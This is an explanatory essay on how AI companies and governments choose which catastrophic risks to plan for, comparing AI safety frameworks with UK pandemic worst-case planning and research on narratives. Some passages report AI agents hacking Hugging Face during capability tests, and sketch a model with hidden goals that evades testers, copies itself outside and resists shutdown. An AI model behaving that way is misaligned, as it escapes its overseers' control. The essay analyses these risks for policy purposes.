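In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked dangers. It said that persuasion did not fit its new criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions across society, such as laws on labelling the origin of AI content. It said it would still ban the use of its products for political campaigning and investigate influence operations. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another critical commentary, objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

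Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its framework, presenting this as a way to put its earlier research on the subject into practice. The framework had started in May 2024 with autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI policies. In February 2025 the company had added deceptive alignment, the danger that a model only pretends to share its developers' aims.

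Google DeepMind defined the danger as misuse of a model to change beliefs and behaviour "in identified high stakes contexts", as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The restriction to high stakes excludes minor harms, such as persuading people to buy the wrong shampoo. A spokesperson also told Axios that the company had new tests, some with human participants. Both companies were looking at much the same technology in the same year, so the different outcomes probably came from how they defined the harm and what they wanted to take responsibility for.

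In May 2026, OpenAI then brought manipulation back in the legal document, but not on the list it chose for itself. The company calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, doesn't set the detailed tiers it uses for the other three dangers, and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing before it. OpenAI's stated opinion of the danger hardly changed, which is fairly good evidence that it brought manipulation back because of the law.

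### The letter on synthetic DNA

On 4 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders and keep records. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, also signed. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the letter.

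In the letter's threat model, attackers have long been able to order genetic material, but most lacked the knowledge to use it. AI systems now beat virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in their own fields, so there is "a real possibility" that this barrier will "meaningfully erode", as quoted in Newswav's *Sam Altman joins rivals in call to prevent AI-developed bioweapons*. Screening orders would stop an attacker at a later step, even one who had used an AI model with no safeguards.

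The proposal puts the work on DNA companies, so a cynic could point out that the AI executives who signed were asking Congress to regulate another industry. Leaders of DNA companies also signed, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Many suppliers already screen voluntarily, as The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* notes, and they may be glad to see competitors bear the same cost. The signatories also included Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Another signatory, Ben Brooks, wrote of "unusual bedfellows" in a comment reproduced in Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026).

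### Do the lists serve the companies?

Critics can accept that the dangers AI companies track are real and still say that the companies, out of self-interest, favour the ones that make their products look impressive or suit large firms. This charge is more specific than the claim that AI companies invented the catastrophe.

The design of the frameworks gives the critics some support. Every threshold marks a level of ability, so a company can't announce that its model has become dangerous without also announcing that it has become impressive. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical, it told the public that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, an ability security firms would pay for. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to require better security from AI developers and users, which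 would place duties on OpenAI itself. It also urged them to give defenders access to advanced AI, which would bring the company customers.

Capability thresholds can't cover harms that come from a model being weak, such as confident but wrong medical advice. Job loss is awkward for the companies to track because replacing paid work is part of what they sell.

The timing of OpenAI's decision to stop testing specifically for persuasion also looks suspicious. Recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had until then said it would not release a model rated above medium, so a rating one level higher would have been a commercial problem. The timing doesn't prove a commercial motive. OpenAI demoted nuclear weapons in the same revision, which is harder to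 explain by commercial interest, and the new rules allowed the release of models rated "high" if they had adequate safeguards. OpenAI could remove much of the suspicion by publishing how persuasion scored on each of the five criteria.

Defenders of the lists reply that these dangers are severe, that companies can test for them, and that companies have something to lose by admitting to them. People outside the companies also consider the dangers severe. In a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and other means of mass harm at 12% by 2030, even with efforts to prevent it. The survey defined a catastrophe as over a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which reports the survey, adds that nearly every AI leader its writers ask in private names a deadly pathogen as their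 greatest worry. The survey is better evidence, because executives know that what they tell a journalist may be published.

The events of August 2026 are the best test of expense so far. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It also required expensive new monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a fifth of the machine, which is an overstatement because the figure applies only to the monitored work.

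This evidence is hard to interpret because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and a company might tighten security after such an embarrassment whether or not it had a framework. Date and scope help to separate some of the measures. OpenAI says it restricted its research clusters immediately after the hack. On 7 August it decided that Astra might be Critical, and then extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. That extension followed from the threshold, so tracking cyberattacks did change what the company did. Some of Astra's training continued under the stricter rules, while many other tasks stayed paused.

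Testing for a danger can also create one. When the agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and had reduced their safeguards so that the tests would show what they could do. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model because the company had underestimated it.

Large firms can absorb the cost of monitoring more easily than small ones. If legislators copy the companies' frameworks, that expense may keep out competitors, even if nobody intended that. But big companies have also loosened their commitments as these became more likely to constrain them. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promises in 2026, and OpenAI's 2025 framework allows weaker safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then disclose the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk won't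 rise meaningfully. A company that tracked dangers purely to raise its rivals' costs would have less reason to loosen its own commitments.

Lists from outside the industry suggest that self-interest affects what companies leave out more than what they include. The Canadian foresight office, which doesn't sell AI, also ranked cyberattacks and runaway AI highly. But the disruption it ranked first, the loss of any shared sense of what is true, is closer to the danger OpenAI dropped.

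## What pandemic planning shows about choosing a worst case

Covid-19 made it possible to compare a government's worst-case planning with a real catastrophe. Nobody can yet do this for the worst cases that governments and companies have written for AI. Britain had planned against a reasonable worst case for years when the pandemic arrived in 2020. A public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, chaired by the retired judge Baroness Hallett, later examined that planning. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

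### A choice between 820,000 deaths and 200

In 2019 the National Security Risk Assessment, the classified document behind the public risk register, had two scenarios for human infectious disease.

| | Pandemic influenza | Other emerging infection |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| Casualties (harm short of death) | 32.8 million, half the population | 2,000 |
| Countermeasures assumed | None | Basic contact tracing, which controls the outbreak |

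The influenza figures include one death for every 40 casualties, or 2.5%. The 2016 edition had the same ratio, with 750,000 deaths and 30 million casualties, so the later increase seems to reflect a larger population rather than a deadlier virus.

The health department based the figure of 200 on a single outbreak, that of SARS in 2002–03. Before that, in February 2013, the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, which advises the department, had called an outbreak of a new infection likely but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The department still ended up with a precise and very small number. SARS was also a misleading example to use alone, because health authorities had managed to contain it. If they had failed, it might have become a pandemic.

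An official who read both scenarios could reasonably conclude that any disease that could kill hundreds of thousands of people would be influenza. Hallett found that this signalled to everyone in emergency planning that they did not need to prepare separately for any other kind of pandemic.

Officials could have avoided this result under the rules for including a scenario. In 2019 they left out any risk they thought had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening within a year or two. A coronavirus pandemic would surely have passed that test, since two new coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had spread to humans in the previous 20 years. But a scenario also had to represent others of its kind, and officials assumed that influenza could represent every pandemic.

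Contact tracing, in which health workers find and warn the people an infected person has met, shows what went missing. In the small scenario, planners assumed that basic tracing would stop the outbreak. In the large one they counted no countermeasures at all. Nobody had to ask what it would take to trace contacts for a disease that had spread across the country. (The different assumptions also exaggerate the gap between the two death tolls, since one disease runs unchecked and the other meets a successful response.)

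The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report*, published in November 2026, examines the consequences. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, which summarises its findings, Britain had a reliable test in January 2020 but lacked coordinated laboratory capacity, and widespread community testing stopped by March. That left policymakers with little data on how the virus was spreading. People later told to isolate got too little money and practical help.

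From 2008 to 2019, the country's risk assessments repeatedly referred to a national plan for SARS that would provide the basis for dealing with any future outbreak. The inquiry asked for the plan, never received it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed. It did receive an interim plan that a health agency wrote in 2003 and a MERS plan that a successor agency had marked for internal use.

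### Expected deaths and actual deaths

When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials told him that an influenza pandemic had a 3% chance of happening in any year, because there had been three in the 20th century. They put the reasonable worst case at 750,000 deaths. Multiplying the two gives a rough measure of the risk:

0.03 × 750,000 = 22,500 expected deaths a year

This is too high for an average, because the 3% covers every influenza pandemic, mild or severe, while the 750,000 deaths are for a very bad one. As an invented example, suppose one pandemic in three reached the worst case and the other two killed 50,000 people each. The average pandemic would then kill about 283,000 people, and the expected toll would fall to 8,500 deaths a year.

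Even if the SARS-based outbreak happened every year, it would kill 200 people a year, less than 1% of the influenza figure. An official ranking the two scenarios by expected deaths would have been right to spend almost nothing on it. The mistake was that nobody had written a third scenario, in which a disease other than influenza caused a large pandemic. With 400,000 deaths and a yearly chance of only 0.5%, that scenario would have come to 2,000 expected deaths a year, ten times as many as a SARS-based outbreak every year. These numbers are invented too, but even a very rough guess would have put a large coronavirus outbreak on the list.

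Covid killed over 200,000 people in the UK, according to the UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026), part of its new pandemic strategy. That is about a quarter of the deaths in the influenza scenario and a thousand times those in the other scenario. But the influenza figure did not account for countermeasures, and the Covid deaths occurred despite lockdowns and, later, vaccines. It is more comparable to a March 2020 estimate by a team at Imperial College London that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow the virus. By that measure, the planners' influenza figure was right to within a factor of two.

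Pandemic planners were wrong about how the disaster would work. Governments can stockpile antiviral drugs against influenza and expect manufacturers to adapt an existing vaccine. They had neither option against the new coronavirus, so for most of the first year they depended on keeping infected people away from others, which they had prepared for least. A planner who predicts the number of deaths correctly but assumes the wrong disease can provide enough mortuaries and still have far too few laboratories.

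### The inquiry's five flaws

Hallett identified five major flaws in how officials assessed risk:

1. They relied too much on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, and on its likelihood.
2. They planned to cope with illness and death rather than to prevent the disease from spreading.
3. They took too little account of how one emergency can set off others, including through the government's own response.
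4. They overlooked long-term risks and the range of people who would be vulnerable.
5. They failed to connect the assessment to a strategy and to what the country could actually do.

Only the first of these would go away if officials simply wrote more scenarios.

The second came partly from a defensible choice in the 2019 assessment, which left out countermeasures because their effect would depend on the virus and was hard to predict. But a death toll estimated without countermeasures doesn't show planners how many lives a countermeasure could save. A testing system that cut deaths by 10% would have saved 82,000 people in the influenza scenario, but nobody using the assessment had a reason to work that out. Hancock called the assumption a failure of "doctrine". Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told the prime minister in October 2013 that officials used the assessment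 fairly well for handling emergencies and clearing up afterwards, but less consistently for prevention.

On the third flaw, a government board acknowledged in April 2022 that the assessments still did not fully cover the risks of lockdowns and similar measures. Lockdown had contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

The fourth flaw grew worse as other governments copied the document. Scottish officials produced their own assessment in 2018, but they replaced the UK population figures with Scottish ones without adequately analysing what might make people in Scotland more vulnerable. Wales relied on the UK version. One mistaken scenario from London therefore shaped planning in all four UK nations.

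To correct the fifth, Hallett suggests that officials list the capabilities a risk calls for, then recalculate the risk based on the capabilities the country has. A country that can test and trace on a large scale faces a smaller risk from the same virus than one that can't.

### Would another scenario have helped?

Hallett treats the missing scenario as a cause of the missing capabilities, and the records partly support this. The country was weakest at the things that neither scenario called for on a large scale. But in 2016 British officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, in Exercise Alice, and the rehearsal did not lead them to build a large testing system. Money was also short. Northern Ireland's health department warned in its 2018/19 risk register that the health sector might be unable to respond to an emergency, and later told the inquiry that it had lacked the resources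 to act on the warning.

After a MERS outbreak killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the government changed its rules so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. This helped the country test widely in early 2020, so preparing for a coronavirus was both possible and worthwhile. But South Korean officials were reacting to a real outbreak, which is likely to have moved them more than a page in a classified document would have moved British ministers. A third scenario would probably have made it easier to argue for laboratories in Britain, but it would not have guaranteed the money for them.

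Katharine Hammond, who from 2016 to 2020 ran the Cabinet Office unit that produced the assessments, defended the approach. She told the inquiry that it was not reasonable to plan for everything that could happen. Instead, she said, the system used the assessment to identify the capabilities the country needed and relied on adapting them quickly to events. She added that several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources and that her unit "did not realistically have the capacity".

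She has a point about cost, because officials would have to research and update every extra scenario, and pandemics were only one of many risks in the assessment. But one extra scenario would have been enough in this case, and writing it would have cost far less than the laboratories. Her argument about adapting capabilities is weaker, because it works only if the country has something suitable to adapt, and planning for influenza had not produced a testing system that anyone could expand.

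Other witnesses called Covid a "black swan", an event that nobody could have foreseen. Hallett rejected this because SARS and MERS had already occurred. She accepted that influenza was and remains the greatest pandemic risk, as experts throughout the Western world had advised. But she criticised officials for focusing on the most likely pandemic and neglecting the others. That seems fair, although it would have been harder to judge before 2020.

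### The government keeps its benchmark

Hallett recommended moving away from single reasonable worst cases. The UK government (2025) agreed in January 2025 that officials should not plan around one in isolation, and noted that its guidance already required departments to generate several scenarios. But it kept the reasonable worst case as "the appropriate benchmark for developing generic response capabilities", meaning capabilities that the country can use in many kinds of emergency.

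The two positions are closer than they sound. If the government published five benchmarks, each department would be tempted to pick the one that was cheapest to prepare for. A single worst case works well for planning what almost every severe pandemic requires, such as hospital beds, but badly for what only some require, and officials can't tell from one scenario which needs are which. They could use the worst case to decide how much generic equipment to buy, then check the other scenarios for needs that the worst case leaves out. If those scenarios had included a coronavirus pandemic, the check would quickly have shown the need for national contact tracing.

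The worst case has changed little since 2019. In the 2025 edition of the public register, half the population falls ill, 1.34 million people go to hospital and 840,000 die. The scenario now covers any respiratory infection rather than influenza alone, which corrects the omission that Covid exposed, but the figures still assume no countermeasures.

Planning around the worst case has changed more. In March 2026 a new pandemic strategy replaced the 2011 influenza plan (National Health Executive, *UK overhauls pandemic preparedness with new strategy*). It commits all four UK governments to preparing for five routes of transmission: respiratory, oral, blood or sexual, touch, and carriers such as mosquitoes. For England, the UK government (2026) promised contact tracing that can grow with an outbreak and testing that can reach the whole population, backed by about £1 billion for health protection.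 UKHSA (2026), the national health security agency, promised to start developing variations of the worst case for every route. Some of its planning assumptions now include countermeasures. In autumn 2025 thousands of people took part in Exercise Pegasus, a national rehearsal whose organisers deliberately chose a scenario different from previous pandemics.

Much of the work is unfinished. In July 2025 the UK government (2025) expected to complete its respiratory response plan that summer and then adapt it to the other transmission routes. By March 2026 officials had tested a draft of the plan but had not yet adapted it. They had also begun work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot method for assessing how well the country could respond to a broader range of scenarios. The academy had recommended in 2021 that likelihood should not be the main reason for prioritising one risk over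 another.

In *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), the Scottish Government promises a single risk assessment tailored to Scotland but still based on the UK one. In *Are we ready?* (November 2026), the House of Lords National Resilience Committee says the country's resilience plans are largely out of date because they deal with one emergency at a time, when several could happen together or set each other off. Hallett had made much the same criticism more than two years earlier.

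### Preparing for an unknown disease

The World Health Organization (WHO) tried another approach in 2018, when it added "Disease X" to its list of priority diseases for research. The name stands for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect people. Adding it to the list gave funders a reason to pay for research that would help against almost any new disease, such as vaccine technology that scientists can adapt quickly.

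Disease X is much less useful to a hospital, because it has no specified size, speed or route of transmission. It is also a poor test of a budget. Almost any purchase might help against an unknown disease, so officials could claim to be prepared whatever they had bought.

In 2024 the WHO published a revised approach, *Pathogens prioritization*, for which more than 200 scientists assessed 1,652 pathogens in 28 families of viruses and one group of bacteria. Within many families they chose prototypes, which researchers study closely in the hope that what they learn will apply to related pathogens, including undiscovered ones. Covid provides good evidence for this idea. Scientists working on MERS had already found a way to stabilise the protein that a coronavirus uses to enter cells, and several vaccine developers used the same technique against Covid.

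Pathogen families are most useful for developing vaccines and drugs. Britain groups pathogens more coarsely, by five routes of transmission, which suits other decisions, such as whether to buy masks or control mosquitoes. The UK strategy notes that there is still no vaccine for HIV, so for some diseases planners may have to rely mainly on these other measures for decades. Planners can't tell from either grouping how bad an outbreak could be. Coronaviruses cause some common colds as well as Covid, so someone still has to choose a worst case for each family or route.

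### What AI planners can borrow

Pandemic planning applies most directly to the engineered pandemic. A pathogen made with the help of AI would still have to spread by some route, and health workers could test for it and trace contacts in much the same way as in a natural outbreak. Planners would need to change some assumptions, though. Attackers might release a pathogen in several cities at once, which would make early containment much harder than when an outbreak starts in one place.

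For cyberattacks and loss of control, the planning method is more useful than the equipment. Officials could group AI scenarios by what it would take to stop the system, much as British planners now group pandemics by route of transmission. A developer can switch off a dangerous model that runs only on its own computers, but if copies are running on thousands of hijacked machines, network operators in many countries would have to act together. If hospitals and banks depended on the system, switching it off would itself do serious harm. This grouping is only an illustration, but a government that had prepared just for the first case would have little ready for the others.

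People who write AI scenarios should also state which safeguards they assume will work. A scenario in which the developer notices the problem at once and shuts the system down has the same weakness as the British scenario based on SARS, which is that the damage is small because the response succeeds. The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 is a real event that investigators can study, but it ended without a catastrophe. A planner who based a worst case on it alone would be repeating the health department's mistake.

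British officials got their 3% by counting three influenza pandemics in a century, but the same method can't give a probability for AI because there has been no AI catastrophe to count. A planner could survey experts and multiply their average guess at the probability by an imagined death toll. The result would look like the 22,500 but have even less evidence behind it. The Royal Academy of Engineering's advice to give likelihood less weight is therefore even more relevant to AI than to pandemics, but it doesn't help planners estimate the size of an AI catastrophe, which is also largely guesswork.

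An AI worst case would also go out of date much sooner. British officials could use nearly the same influenza figures from 2014 to 2019 because the danger had hardly changed, but the low end of the AI capability scale that the Government Office for Science chose in 2023 was obsolete within three years. Human attackers can also read a published worst case and plan around it. British officials now update the national assessment several times a year, so they could keep an AI worst case fairly current if they wrote one.

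## How vivid stories change judgement and what they leave out

Planners have no past AI catastrophes to count, so they rely heavily on stories. A story can alert officials to a danger they would otherwise have missed. But psychologists have found that stories distort how likely people think a danger is, and critics complain that stories about AI catastrophe draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. There is much better evidence that stories distort judgements of likelihood than that they draw attention away from present harm.

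### Why detail makes a story convincing

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked the other group how likely it was that both this suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland would happen. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension happens whenever both events do. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the combination.

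People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two events together more likely than one of them alone. Here the invasion supplied a reason for the diplomatic break, which made the break easier to believe. A motive can also make an event easier to believe. In another of the experiments, published in 1983, students ranked by likelihood what police might conclude about a businessman under investigation. When one statement said that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the statement added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did.

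People who write AI scenarios add causes and motives all the time. Suppose a company trains a model that has hidden goals, its testers miss them, the company lets the model run its servers, the model copies itself to outside machines, and nobody manages to shut the copies down. Give each of these five steps an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened (the figures are invented):

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

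Each of the five steps is likely, at 80%, but the chance that all five happen is only 33%. A sixth step, in which a rival's product launch makes the testers hurry, would make the story more convincing. If that step also had an 80% chance, the chance of the whole story would fall to 26%.

The 33% is the chance of this one story, and the same disaster could happen in other ways. If there were three independent routes, each with a 33% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 70%. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge by scenarios tend to overestimate the chance that a plan with several likely steps will succeed, and to underestimate the chance of a failure that could happen in many unlikely ways. A sceptic who divides an AI disaster into ten steps and multiplies their probabilities to get a tiny number has therefore shown only that one story is unlikely.

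The forecasters in Istanbul can reasonably be defended, because each saw only one version of the question and so none contradicted themselves. Those who got the short version may not have thought of Poland, in which case the story corrected an estimate that was too low. Tversky and Kahneman agreed that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. But this defence doesn't cover the students who estimated two percentages side by side in a survey question about men's health. Of these students, 65% gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had a heart attack.

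### Availability, anchoring and fear

Availability is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people estimated that seven-letter words ending in "-ing" were three times as common as seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place. They can't be more common, since every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" in sixth place, but they are easier to think of.

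Scenarios that officials have already read come to mind easily too. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, cite research showing that 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at RAND in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, an unlikely way for a war to start. They argue that planning for such an attack led the military to keep its weapons ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely. This may overstate the scenarios' influence, since the short flight time of Soviet missiles was a reason for haste even without them.

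Anchoring occurs when a first number or idea pulls later estimates towards it. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of UN members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Starting from one scenario could anchor a planner in the same way. Montgomery and Nelson warn that this can happen even when decision-makers receive several scenarios, because they often settle on one. They add that by commissioning stories about one threat, a government can make that threat seem more likely to its own staff.

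The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it probability neglect when strong emotion makes people ignore how likely an outcome is. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the penalty was the loss of $20, those amounts were $1 and $18. If people respond to extinction as they did to the shock, they may react much the same to a 10% chance of it as to a 0.1% chance. As a real case, Montgomery and Nelson give the "one percent doctrine", which they connect with the alarm over Iraq's weapons programmes. Under this doctrine, US officials treated a 1% chance of a serious threat as a certainty.

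Officials can also dismiss a real threat because it seems too unlikely. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies had warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but did not act on them for this reason. Some people may also turn away from a frightening story. Trippenbach and colleagues list the wish to avoid thinking about death as one reason extinction messages have failed to mobilise the public.

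These experiments mostly involved quick answers from people with little at stake, so they don't show how a minister would decide with advisers and several months to think. Politicians do seem to react to stories, though. President Bill Clinton increased spending on biodefence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a thriller with a biologically implausible premise. He had other reasons, including the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground.

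### Do catastrophe stories crowd out present harms?

One harm crowds out another when it takes attention, money or legislation that the other would have received. Critics plausibly argue that this is happening with AI. Governments employ few people who understand the technology, and legislators can pass only so many bills in a session. If officials rank harms by size, extinction will always come first, however weak the evidence for it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) add that the extinction story has already reached the most senior politicians. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a campaign group's warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament.

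Bareis and colleagues also reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and little discussion of who owns the technology or the infrastructure it depends on. Their search, done in September 2024, left out blogs, books and reports, where they say most of the debate takes place. One part of their political history is also doubtful. They name the investor Marc Andreessen among those whose ties helped to put existential risk at the centre of US policy, although he is one of the best-known opponents of regulating AI on those grounds.

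In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess the critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. For the claim to hold, such talk would have to cause certain effects, such as more investment in AI or legislators concentrating on future systems, and those effects would have to reduce the attention given to present harms. They judge the claim largely unsupported, though they concede that there could be some trade-offs. Their best counterexample comes from California in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction risk, but the example is easy to check. However, it covers only one state in one year.

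The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, about either AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ between groups in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

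The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. But after correction for the number of tests, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

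This is good evidence that a few headlines don't stop people worrying about bias or job losses. We can learn little from it about the effects of years of repeated coverage, or about crowding out in government. A survey participant can give every danger a high rating, but if a ministry has ten AI specialists and assigns six to bioweapons, only four remain for everything else, however worried all ten are about discrimination. Officials also face pressure from ministers, lobbyists and court deadlines, which the experiments did not include.

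Much less research has been done on policymakers themselves. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites only one earlier study of US policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials. In late 2021, researchers emailed about 7,300 US state legislators to see what would interest them in AI policy. According to LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), stories drew as much interest as expert information, and arguments about ethical harm drew as much as arguments about economic competition, in both parties. So a story about a present harm can also get an official's attention. But the researchers measured interest rather than votes, and they did not test stories about extinction.

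Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, coded all 18 reports that AI committees in US states had published and compared them with the research literature on AI risks.

| Risk | Share of research papers | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
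| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 41% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

(The text of the study gives 13% for cyberattacks and weapons in state reports, but only the table's 16% fits a whole number of reports, namely three.)

Concern about catastrophe has clearly not pushed discrimination out of these reports. If anything is drawing attention away from harms, it is probably the economic promise of AI, because the committees discussed benefits in more depth than risks in every sector. They also heard more from industry than from unions or community groups. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from industry. But mentioning a harm in a report does not commit money to addressing it. State committees also deal with schools, benefits and policing, where discrimination is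 an everyday problem, so national security officials might well have written something different.

Legislators can also talk a lot about one harm and then propose rules for another. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) covers what members of 33 parliaments said about AI and work. Lost jobs and incomes made up 53.1% of what they said about threats. But when they talked about regulation, their most common topic was copyright and the protection of creative work and the media, at 36.1%. The study covers only speeches about work, so it can't show whether talk about catastrophe took time away from talk about jobs, but it does show why counting expressions of concern is a poor way to measure policy.

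In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared the stories told by three camps in the AI debate, using one text from each. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represented people worried about extinction. Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represented those who want to speed AI up, and a research philosophy from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represented critics of present harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each camp presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its own remedy, and that this narrows the choices governments consider.

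One text per camp is too little to show what the whole camp believes, and no number of manifestos could show an effect on policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that it is unclear how these ideas reach policymakers. They point to laws that resemble the stories, such as US reporting rules based on computing power, but the resemblance could have other causes. Their idea of a fixed future is also very broad, because it includes warnings about what will happen if nobody acts. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" for AI development, and DAIR says people can refuse to build harmful systems, so both think people can still act.

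### What single-event stories omit

Even if catastrophe stories don't draw attention away from other harms, they can leave officials with a poor idea of what to look for. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that thought experiments about superintelligence are vivid and easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make the scenarios they describe the greatest risk. A story about a single event needs an attacker or an accident, and a moment when things go wrong, but several serious harms involve none of these.

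The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, manipulation, insecure systems, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights each do limited damage, but together they weaken a society's ability to recover. A shock it would once have survived then causes it to collapse. Accumulative harm can also continue without ending in collapse. If Kasirzadeh is right, work on misinformation or surveillance is also work on existential risk, and much of the dispute over whether one distracts from the other rests on a false choice.

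In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without any AI system rebelling. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. This need gives ordinary people some influence, even where their votes count for little. As AI takes over the work, the need shrinks. A company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that replaces them, and a state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its people, as is already the case in some oil-rich states. Those companies can then use their wealth to lobby for rules that suit them. Each step may be legal and even popular, and by the time people want to reverse the process, they may no longer be able to.

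This argument is also speculative. It depends on AI replacing most human work, and on voters and owners failing to use their power before they lose it. People could, for example, tax AI companies heavily and share the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition between countries makes this hard, and that people would be losing the influence they need for such reforms. Neither side can point to a measurement that would settle the disagreement, so gradual disempowerment is harder to test than a model's skill at hacking.

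Concentration of power gets less attention than experts think it deserves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the full results of the survey of 272 researchers by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The researchers surveyed put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years above 10% for centralised power, and also for inequality and unemployment, even with practical steps to reduce each risk. Measures against the headline scenarios could concentrate power further. If a government lets only a few approved companies run the most capable biological models, fewer people can misuse them, but those companies become more powerful. An official who had read only the pandemic story would probably not think of this drawback.

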